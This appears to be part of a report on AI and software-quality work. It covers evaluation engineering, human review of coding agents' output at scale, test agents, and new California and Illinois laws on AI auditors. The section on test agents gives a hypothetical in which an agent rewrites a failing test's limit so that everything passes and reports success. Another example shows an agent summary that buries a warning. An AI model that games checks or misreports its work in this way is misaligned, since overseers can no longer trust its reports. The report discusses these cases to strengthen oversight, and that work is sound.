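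The spread of prompt engineering as a skill is much better documented. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) analysed more than 150,000 English-language job postings from 2018 to 2025 and found a sharp rise after 2021 in mentions of skills such as prompt engineering and model validation. KDnuggets' *The AI Skills That Actually Show Up in Job Postings Right Now*, which summarises other firms' data, reports that 7 per cent of some 360,000 postings from late 2025 to mid-2026 mentioned prompt engineering. Employers who want the skill now usually want it as part of another job, though KDnuggets goes too far in saying that they are not hiring standalone prompt engineers, since Adobe had recently advertised for one.

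On this evidence, prompt engineering has not become a profession. Its techniques quickly become outdated, few employers hire for it separately, and it generally requires no qualification. O*NET, the American government's occupational database, had no entry for it when Rawat searched in June 2026. The missing entry is weak evidence by itself, because Rawat says that O*NET last expanded its technology-related occupations in 2019.

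### From prompts to evaluation

Careful wording, one half of the prompt engineer's work, matters less than it did because models have become better at understanding plain requests and software can do some of the rewording. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* proposes adapting prompts automatically when a firm changes its model, using the regression test cases as training data. People would still have to do the other half of the work, supplying good test cases and deciding what counts as a pass. Vu and Oppenlaender likewise expect people to go on specifying goals and evaluating output after agents take over the prompting.

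This testing work has grown into evaluation engineering, which means building and maintaining repeatable tests, called evaluations or evals, of how an AI system behaves on a set of cases. An evaluation engineer collects the cases, writes the scoring rules, builds the software that runs them, and investigates the results. KDnuggets cites an analysis of 390 adverts for AI engineers in 2026, of which 56 per cent mentioned evaluation. *From Prompt Engineer to AI Product Manager*, a Leavey School of Business blog post that promotes the school's degrees, describes product managers as designing evaluations and setting the acceptable error rate. KPMG's advert for a technical product manager described much the same work.

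AISI hires software engineers for part of this work. Its *Software Engineer* advertisement is for a job in the group that builds Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework, and the systems that run evaluations at scale. AISI lists prompt engineering as one of Inspect's facilities. In *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, the institute also offered to pay outsiders for new evaluations of autonomous systems and sought to license agent scaffolds. Improving such scaffolds was also part of its senior prompt engineer's job.

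Most of an evaluation engineer's work resembles a test engineer's. Both turn requirements into test cases, automate them, rerun them after every change, and trace failures to a cause. The statistics that evaluation engineers use also have a precedent in quality control, where inspectors accept or reject a batch of circuit boards based on a sample. But a test engineer in a software firm normally expects every regression test to pass, and one failure can hold up a release, whereas an evaluation engineer accepts failures up to an agreed rate.

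She also has to check how accurately the answers are graded. Suppose a second model grades the mechanics' assistant, and it wrongly fails 5 per cent of good answers and wrongly passes 20 per cent of bad ones. A prompt with a true pass rate of 92 per cent will then score 89 per cent, and one with a true rate of 88 per cent will score 86, so a difference of four points is measured as three. To estimate the grader's error rates, the engineer needs people who know lifts to grade a sample of the same answers, so that she can compare their verdicts with the model's. Test engineers also meet faulty tests, but a conventional test that checks whether a door reopens within half a second doesn't misjudge a fixed share of good doors.

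A prompt engineer who works with agents has to read transcripts of their runs as well as scores. In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. The nearest equivalent in ordinary testing is reading a program's log after a crash, although an evaluator also has to read the transcripts of runs that appear to have succeeded.

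A good test engineer with some training in statistics and language models could probably do all of this. The better argument for a separate evaluator is independence, which matters as much for prompts as for door software. The lift company could get this independence by giving the test cases to someone other than the prompt's author, and it already employs testers who didn't write the software they test.

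## Who checks the work of AI coding agents?

When a coding agent changes the lift company's door software, someone has to decide whether the company should use the change. Software teams normally decide this by reviewing a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits to the main copy of the code. A reviewer reads the edits, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects them before anyone merges them. Agents can produce pull requests much faster than people can read them, and the proposals for new jobs in software teams are largely a response to that.

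### The proposed division of work

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *SDAD*, propose that people write a detailed specification, agents write the code from it, other agents verify the result independently, and a person signs off at fixed points. They reason that agents can now read much of a codebase at once and write code quickly, so the main limit on a project is how clearly people state what they want. Under their proposal, the agent that writes a change would not be allowed to release it. The paper supports this way of working with other people's evidence and does not report a trial of it.

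At the lift company, a developer would write the plan for a change to the doors and approve the agent's approach before it starts. While it works, she acts as an agent supervisor, deciding which files and systems it may touch, dividing the job into pieces small enough to review, and stopping the agent if it goes wrong. The tester, who used to write the tests for the door software, now reads agent-generated tests and checks whether they would fail if the doors were slow.

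QA would set the evaluation policy, the rules that apply to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The policy defines what counts as correct, for example that the doors reopen within half a second in each of 50 runs. It specifies what the tests must cover, such as every door mode, including the one firefighters use. It also sets out when to roll back to the previous version, for example if reports of door faults in the first week are more than double the usual number.

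Developers who use agents seem to favour a similar division. In August and September 2026, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt asked developers who should do each of 19 tasks (*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, 2026). The table shows the answers of 171 people who used coding agents at least monthly and, for comparison, 69 non-users. "Person" includes "the human alone" and "mainly the human", and "agent" works the same way.

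| Task | Person | Both equally | Agent | Person (non-users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% | 96% |
| Say what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% | 95% |
| Define what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% | 89% |
| Design the agent's environment and safety boundaries | 69% | 17% | 14% | 88% |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% | 51% |
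| Split work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% | 55% |
| Implement a change and check it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% | 59% |

Agent users want to keep the decisions at the beginning and end of a task and hand over most of the work in between. They split evenly on review. Both groups agreed almost unanimously that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. Dividing the work into reviewable pieces, one of the supervisor's duties, is already moving to agents. The researchers had studied four prominent early adopters from 2025, all of whom did this themselves, but most respondents in 2026 thought the agent should do at least half of it.

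The survey is not representative, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and 63 per cent of those who named a country worked in Germany. The questions were about who should do the work, so the answers may not match what developers do in practice. The scale ran only from "human" to "agent", so the results cannot show whether a developer or someone from QA should define the evidence.

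### Does QA become obsolete or more central?

The claim that agents make conventional QA obsolete concerns the tasks at the bottom of the table. A testing team spends much of its day writing test cases, running them and reporting failures, and a coding agent can do all three while it writes the code. A second agent can review the change within minutes. If those checks are good enough, a separate team that tests after the developers have finished mostly adds delay.

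The opposing claim is that QA matters more when code takes less effort to write, because a team then spends more of its effort deciding what the code should do and whether the evidence shows that it does it. QA staff have always worked on both. Capgemini's *World Quality Report 2025-26*, based on a survey of 2,000 executives in 23 countries, makes this case. It describes quality engineering, its name for QA and testing, as changing from a gatekeeper into a strategic function, and urges firms to challenge "outdated narratives" that it is replaceable. Capgemini and its subsidiary Sogeti sell testing services, and OpenText, which published the report with them, sells testing software, so all three would lose business if QA became obsolete.

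Both claims could be true of the same firm, which might need fewer people to run tests and more to judge evidence. But QA staff don't have to do the judging. If the developers who supervise the agents also define the evidence, the firm still has human judgement but may have no testing team.

By the report's own figures, QA departments are in a weak position to claim the new work. Only 15 per cent of organisations used AI in quality engineering across the whole enterprise, 30 per cent used it in some operations, 43 per cent were experimenting with it, and 11 per cent did not use it, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. Organisations reported an average productivity gain of 19 per cent, but a third saw little effect. Only about a third of test cases ran automatically, and only a fifth of agile teams, which develop software in short cycles, included quality engineers.

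These are executives' estimates from 2025, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, 95 per cent reportedly used generative AI to create test data, but 11 per cent had not adopted it in quality engineering. The two questions probably went to different groups or used different definitions. The figures also measure whether testers use AI, and provide little evidence about whether testers check the code that AI writes.

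Capgemini recommends "dedicated AI-QE roles" with their own budget and authority, because otherwise no one takes responsibility for AI in testing. It also recommends hiring outside experts, a service it sells. Its advice on training is more useful. It says firms should test staff before and after a course to see whether they can challenge an AI system's output.

### How much can people review?

Suppose a reviewer at the lift company receives 40 changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each. Reviewing takes her 20 hours, about half her working week. If developers submit 2.09 times as many changes, she receives about 84 and needs about 42 hours, which leaves no time for anything else. To stay within 20 hours, she could spend about 14 minutes on each change, or keep spending 30 minutes and leave about 44 unread.

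*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the firm paid for AI coding tools without limits on their use. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

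AI may have caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so even that estimate is uncertain. Reviewers had to handle all the extra work, whatever its cause. The firm's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers grew to 1.5 times theirs, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

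The firm coped mainly by changing what review meant:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If the shares in the table apply to a total 3.1 times as large, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while about four times as many went through without a written human comment. It is as if the lift company's reviewer still read some changes for 30 minutes and gave the rest a quick approval or none.

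The available measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the firm merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call a slight drift, though the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of the total. Developers who opened AI-written pull requests were more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week, but they were also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a new feature there. This suggests they were just busier.

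This is the best evidence in the study for the claim that conventional review is dispensable. A firm cut the share of changes that people read, and no obvious failures followed. But changes are reverted only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were looking. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.8. The researchers had no records of defects or incidents, so they rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. They regard the firm as a favourable case because it had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories.

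The reviews that did take place were slower. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging and attracted about 9 per cent more human comments, but they did not need more rounds of revision. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, against about 63 before the rise in volume. Reviewers had not learned to read faster within ten months.

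### Who gets reviewed

Other studies of pull requests seem to disagree about how much scrutiny AI-written code gets. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, and that those of four of the five agents studied drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reported that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their author. Both findings can be true, because a few long discussions can raise the average number of comments, and a person who uses AI on her own project may have nobody to ask for a review. *On Autopilot?* also found that contributors with little ownership of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, which is the opposite of the pattern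 for work done without AI.

Who submits a change may matter more than whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person stayed near 80 per cent for those made without AI, and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a minority of prolific contributors probably accounts for it. Among fleet operators, the people who run many agents, the share fell below 30 per cent. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's work in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written code. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell by about half, and they fell for code written without AI as well.

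Of the roles in these studies, fleet operator is the closest to a full-time agent supervisor. Other people check fleet operators' work the least, even though the operators are not independent of what their agents produce.

Automated reviewers do not fully solve the problem of checking agents' work either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were 21.5 per cent less likely to merge at any given time than the comparison group. The researchers take this as a sign of lower quality or a poor match with what the projects needed. If so, people were still finding reasons to hold back changes after Copilot had reviewed them.

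He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The lift company's reviewer could use such rules to make better use of her 20 hours. Suppose 10 of the 84 weekly changes are safety-related because they affect the doors or the brakes. She reads all 10 in full, which takes five hours, and has time for 30 of the other 74, chosen at random, so each of those has about a 40 per cent chance of being reviewed. Someone other than the developer waiting for approval should decide which changes count as safety-related.

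### More code, but few more releases

If review and release limit what a team can deliver, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week one year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

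The increases in commits and releases are not quite comparable. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate how the newest tools, which work without supervision, affect releases, because those tools cannot release software themselves. Excluding these tools, the increase in commits is about 140 per cent, still far above the 30 per cent increase in releases.

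Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software needs both AI-produced work and human work, and one cannot easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simple version with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, shows how much this matters. If A is the amount of code, H is the human capacity to review and release it, and both start at 1, output is

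Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Output starts at 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises it to 1.24, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. If the firm then also doubled its capacity to review and release, output would reach about 2.27. On these assumptions, an extra reviewer is worth far more to the firm than another coding agent.

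The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. One release can contain any number of commits, so developers might put more commits into each release without releasing more often. The researchers also looked at four app stores and found more new apps but no increase in total use, which could mean that the new apps are poor or that customers have not found them yet. Their data leave out most software that firms write for internal use. At He and colleagues' firm, merged pull requests did keep pace with the code because the firm let many of them pass without a close reading, so a review bottleneck can disappear from the figures when people stop reviewing carefully.

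Eastwood reports that Demirer advises moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, by retraining current staff or by hiring. This advice supports the view that checking becomes more important, but it doesn't establish that the people who check should belong to a new profession, or even to QA.

### A healthcare platform built without a programmer

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who could not check the code by reading it. She had no formal training in software engineering, and she used coding agents to build and run a platform that a healthcare practice uses for notes, scheduling and payroll. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records.

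She added checks as things went wrong. The main agent started each session by reading a rulebook of lessons from earlier sessions. She approved its plan, the change went through the project's tests, and a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation reviewed it. She then tried the change on a private copy of the platform before allowing it into use. Occasionally she ordered wider audits by fresh agents, and for hard decisions she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's replies. The agents had no access to production data.

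When she confirmed a fault, she had the agent fix it, search for similar faults and often add a test. She also recreated the faults to see whether the tests would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Software engineers have long used the same technique, called mutation testing, in which they plant errors in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

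Ferris and Bonilla compare the list of checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when drawing it up. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82 per cent. That is a good result for an amateur, but the references are public and the models that helped her may have learned from them. Covering an item also doesn't prove that the check for it works, and Ferris and Bonilla do not say how many defects the checks caught.

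Several checks did not work. Monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and nobody received a warning. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks fail to run and 88 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 98 per cent, although only 88 per cent of all the checks passed. In the worst incident, a monitor treated legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

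The operator's inspections worked well for things she could judge by using them, such as a scheduling page. The checks failed where she relied on software to report something she could not see. She decided what entered production and which lessons became permanent, but she still had to know what each monitor had checked and how much its report could prove. An experienced QA engineer would probably have asked whether anyone had ever restored a backup. The case suggests that QA engineers already have the skills she lacked, although it covers one person and one platform, and she may have judged her own system leniently.

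The reviewing agents were also from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they could misread a requirement in the same way, even in a fresh conversation.

### When agents write and change the tests

The tester's new job has a similar weakness. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) defines a test agent as an agent that observes changes in a program, pursues testing goals, creates or runs tests, and produces evidence about the result. The paper lists twelve ways an engineer can trust such an agent too much. For example, she may accept its choice of what to test, its expected results, its summary of a run, or its assumption that another agent has done a delegated job. She may also assume that it will ask for help when it needs it.

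Two of the twelve concern tests that agents change. Suppose a coding agent alters the door software and the doors now take 0.8 seconds to reopen. The old test fails because it requires them to reopen within half a second. A test agent that maintains the tests could conclude that this one is out of date and change the limit to 0.8. Every test then passes, and the summary reports a successful run with one test updated. A tester who reads only the summary won't know that the tests no longer check the half-second requirement. Enoiu calls this maintenance over-reliance, the belief that an updated test still serves its original purpose. The other, regeneration over-reliance, means accepting a rewritten set of tests as equal to or better than the old one.

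In his own example, three agents work on an industrial control system. One rewrites the tests after a requirement changes and asks a second to check how the inputs interact. The second reports no failures but has tried only single interactions. A third warns that an important combination remains untested, but the summary obscures the warning.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The experimental evidence that it affects people who supervise test agents is indirect. Enoiu cites a 2024 survey and controlled experiment in which he and two colleagues found signs that testers look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs and stay too close to the first answer they see. He also cites older research showing that automation leaves people less involved in monitoring, which makes it harder for them to step in when something fails. He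 has no data on test agents and describes his list as a working classification.

Ferris and Bonilla cite two further studies. Balepur and colleagues found that people with coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less well, and lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the code without the agent. Huang and colleagues found that models write less accurate tests, and catch fewer bugs, when the code they are given is already wrong. This is a bad combination, because the agent's tests are weakest when the code is faulty and the person reading them understands the code less than if she had written it. Neither study shows how often a tester would approve a bad test. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' firm look like automation bias, but some of those reviewers may have been right that the change was fine.

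Enoiu's main remedy is to have the agent justify each test by stating its goal, the claim it supports, the reason for that claim and the evidence, so that a tester can dispute any of them. For the door test, the goal would be "doors reopen within half a second", and a change to 0.8 seconds would visibly contradict it. This makes errors easier to find, but a tired reader can accept a fluent argument too readily, which is another item on Enoiu's list.

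A firmer safeguard is to limit what the agents may change. The lift company could let agents add tests freely but require a person in QA to approve any change to an expected result, treating it as a change to the requirement. The healthcare case suggests similar limits for monitors, which could report faults but not repair them, and a rule that every report list the checks that did not run.

The company can also measure over-reliance. Enoiu suggests recording how often engineers accept incorrect claims, challenge the agent's output and look at the evidence behind it. A QA engineer could mix 20 deliberately faulty tests into a month's batch and count how many the tester rejects. If the tester rejects 12, the catch rate is 60 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could be between about 36 and 81 per cent. Manufacturers check their inspectors in a similar way, by giving them parts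 with known defects.

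## What does an AI auditor do?

An AI auditor compares an AI system, or an organisation's way of managing one, with stated requirements and reports the result to people who need to rely on it. The reviewers and testers at the lift company all work for it and help it decide what to release. A customer, a regulator or the board may want the opinion of someone who had no part in those decisions. Firms already advertise for AI auditors, and in September 2026 California adopted two laws on who may do some of the work.

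### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a hospital group that owns 300 of the company's lifts will let mechanics use the AI assistant only after an outside audit. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. She will examine the assistant as mechanics used it in the hospitals from January to June, including how the company controlled changes to the prompt and whether the assistant's answers were safe. She will not examine how the supplier trained the model. The hospital group should read the scope closely, because a company can get a favourable report by leaving out whatever works badly.

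The auditor then needs criteria, the requirements against which she will judge the evidence. Under the company's own release rule, a second person must approve every change to the prompt. The company and the hospital group have also agreed that no more than 1 per cent of answers about work in the lift shaft may omit the instruction to isolate the power. Without that limit, she could describe the answers but not judge whether they were acceptable.

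She then needs access to the prompt's version history, the test results, the logs of mechanics' questions, the staff, and a copy of the assistant that she can question freely. She takes the list of prompt changes from the version control system, because a manager who drew it up from approval forms would leave out the changes that nobody approved.

The list has 120 changes, and she gathers evidence on 40 of them, chosen at random. If six of the 120 lacked approval, her sample would include at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time. If only two lacked approval, it would include at least one only 56 per cent of the time. Finding no unapproved changes is therefore good evidence against a widespread problem but weak evidence against a rare one.

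The second criterion requires a test of the assistant itself. She writes 300 questions about work in the shaft instead of using the company's test cases, because the prompt engineer may have adjusted the prompt until it passed them. Four answers omit the instruction, a rate of 1.3 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 3.4 per cent, so she cannot tell whether the assistant meets the limit. If all 300 answers had included the instruction, she could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 1 per cent.

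A finding usually has four parts: the requirement, what the auditor found, the cause, and the possible consequence. In this case, two of the 40 changes had no approval. The cause was an emergency procedure that let one engineer publish a change at night, and one of the two changes deleted the sentence about power for an older type of lift. The auditor shows the company a draft so it can correct factual errors, but she decides the conclusion.

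The company is responsible for fixing the problem, so it restores the sentence and changes the emergency procedure. The auditor can say what would fix the problem, but if she wrote the new procedure, she would be judging her own work in the next audit. Some weeks later, she samples the changes made since the repair and asks new questions.

Her report to the hospital group lists what she examined, the criteria, the results and anything she could not examine. For example, the supplier may have declined to say whether it had updated the model in March. The report covers one system over one period. If the company moves to a different model in July, the hospital group can learn little about the new one from the results of the 300 questions.

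### Auditing controls and testing models

That audit combined a check of the organisation's controls, the procedures that are supposed to keep the assistant safe, with a technical test of the system. The auditor checked approvals for the first and asked 300 questions for the second. Either part can give a good result while the other gives a bad one. The company might approve every change properly using test cases that include no hydraulic lifts, and so miss a dangerous answer about them. Or the assistant might answer well in June although nobody controls changes to it, and answer badly after an edit in July.

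Controls auditors and technical testers also need different skills. A controls auditor needs to know how to sample records, interview staff and judge whether a document proves what the company claims. A technical tester needs statistics and a good knowledge of how to draw out a model's worst behaviour, which is the work AISI advertised. Deloitte's audit manager post was for controls work. Certifying AI management systems is also controls work, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that do it. Anyone commissioning an "AI audit" should ask whether it means controls work or technical testing.

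An internal auditor can do either kind of work. She knows the company and can return at any time, which helps her find problems, but the hospital group has less reason to rely on her because the lift company employs her. An outside auditor is more independent, though the company usually still pays her fee.

### Why internal auditors do not validate models

The professional rules for internal audit are the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards. According to ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), these require auditors to assess whether the organisation identifies, manages and reports its significant risks, including those from technology, but do not require them to validate AI models technically. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, argues that most AI risk lies in governance, accountability and human oversight, and little in the code. It says over 60 per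 cent of organisations using AI have not clearly documented who is accountable for AI-driven decisions, but gives no source for the figure.

Under the three lines model, the engineers who build an AI system and the risk specialists who challenge them are responsible for validating it. If the internal auditor validated the system herself, nobody independent inside the company would be left to judge whether the validation was any good.

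The internal auditor therefore starts by reviewing other people's work. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, advises internal auditors in *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) to request policies, committee minutes, risk assessments, the list of AI systems, validation reports and monitoring dashboards. For AI that a firm rents, it suggests requesting the supplier's security test summaries and notes on model versions. ICAEW adds that auditors should look at behaviour as well as policy, including staff's use of unapproved tools. At the lift company, the internal auditor might take 30 answers that mechanics had reported as wrong and trace who looked at each one, what that person decided, and whether anything changed.

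This division of labour fails if the auditor cannot tell a good validation report from a poor one, and a report on 200 easy questions looks much like one on 200 hard ones. ICAEW wants auditors to treat AI as another source of risk within their existing work, while Wolters Kluwer thinks they must go beyond traditional control testing and examine, for instance, how a firm validates its models and whether its algorithms treat people fairly. An internal auditor could satisfy both by bringing in a specialist to repeat a sample of the validation tests, just as auditors already use specialists for tax or cybersecurity. She would need training to know which specialist to ask for, but that hardly requires a new profession.

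### California's register of AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for them, and SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. Neither law requires a company to have its AI audited.

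AB 1405 covers only some audits. The statute, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses a firm's internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model, where these are necessary for compliance with state law. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of a developer's controls under that framework would probably count. The hospital group's audit would not, because a customer requested those controls and state law did not require them. A purely technical test of a model also seems to fall outside the definition unless it is part of a controls audit.

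From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor gives her business details, the laws under which she audits, any certificates she holds, a description of her services and a standard operating procedure that names the standards she applies. She does not have to pass an examination or hold a certificate. The people she assigns to an audit must collectively have the skills for it, but the statute largely lets her decide whether they do. The register must include a statement that a listing is not an endorsement by the state.

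It is unclear whether the ban applies to internal auditors. The definition of an AI auditor includes only those who assess a system on behalf of a third party, but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. Read literally, it could apply to an employee who checks her own firm's compliance, and she would struggle to meet the independence rules because the firm employs her. Legislators probably did not intend this, and the agency has the power to clarify it by regulation.

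The rules on independence are more demanding than the registration form. An auditor may not take on an audit if she has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence, although a reasonable fee does not count. She may not evaluate her own work, including any system, control or assessment that she materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the firm. An auditing company may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the audited firm in the previous 12 months. So an engineer who left the lift company's AI team in March could not audit the assistant in October, though a former payroll clerk could.

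The rule is weak in the other direction. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited firm during the audit, but she can take one the day after it ends. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have made her wait 12 months.

The statute also lists what a report must contain. The second column of the table shows what each item would look like in the hospital group's audit.

| Required content | Example |
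|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | Prompt changes and safety answers in the hospitals, January to June |
| Results, with the documents that support them | 2 of 40 changes lacked approval, and 4 of 300 answers omitted the power instruction |
| Measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate | Require a second person's approval for emergency changes too |
| Whether the firm has implemented and followed its own safety standards | It had an approval rule and broke it twice in the sample |
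| Limitations, including gaps in evidence or access | The supplier did not say whether the model changed in March |
| A signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements | The auditor's signature |

The auditor gives the report to the audited firm and keeps a copy, with the supporting documents, for at least ten years. The statute doesn't require either of them to publish it. People can report misconduct to the agency, which may remove an auditor from the register after giving her a chance to correct the problem, or refer her to the attorney general.

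The California statute that creates a register of AI auditors also makes special provision for licensed accountants and their firms. It treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards and cover the subject matter the law requires. If one of them breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

### The voluntary tier

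SB 813 creates a higher grade of AI auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which the agency designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to assess them. Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed firm's control. An IVO may accept payment from that firm at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. After its first year, it must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding.

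Companies do not have to hire an IVO, but SB 813 gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law does not create liability solely for failing to follow such a standard.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to set up the register and begin registering auditors by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029, so auditors will have about a year when registration is optional.

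### Objections and replies

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 until the end. It argued in a letter to the bill's author that California should decide which uses of AI need independent checks before creating a category of approved checkers (Business Software Alliance, 2026). It also thought that a state scheme could drift away from international standards, and pointed out that the bill set no minimum experience for an IVO and did not require accreditation or independently validated methods. It preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves.

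The objection about qualifications is correct on the text, because the agency must consider whether an applicant's staff have "sufficient technical expertise" but the statute does not specify how much is sufficient. The agency could still set a high bar in its criteria, so the objection is partly a prediction about how well the agency will do its job.

The Alliance also warned that the clause on lawsuits would push firms into buying audits defensively, and that the bill did not specify who "identifies" a standard or how. A law firm's guide on Mondaq suggests that the pressure is real. The firm advises developers to make a documented decision about voluntary audits, and investors to ask further questions if there is no audit record at all.

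Supporters say the main weakness of self-assessment is that the firm judges itself. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, noted that the governor's panel of AI experts had made independent evaluation a primary recommendation the year before. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both bills as complementary parts of one framework.

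Industry was divided over the laws. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance but supported both measures, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Alliance's members also include EY, one of the largest accounting firms, which has an interest in how the assurance market develops.

The law is weaker than McNerney had planned. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with the law and a higher set for safety. The Alliance welcomed the removal of both in August 2026. Without them, AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exists, two registered auditors could judge the same system by different criteria and both comply with the law.

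### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, explains that developers must write and carry out their own safety frameworks, and that a third party then reports on whether they did.

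This is an audit of a firm's controls against criteria that the firm chose. A developer that promises little can pass easily, just as the lift company would have passed if it had set its limit for unsafe answers at 5 per cent. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would instead require independent evaluations of the models every four months. Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI backed a narrower version, according to the same article. Testing the models directly would reveal dangers that a developer's framework omits, but the testers would still need to define an unacceptable result.

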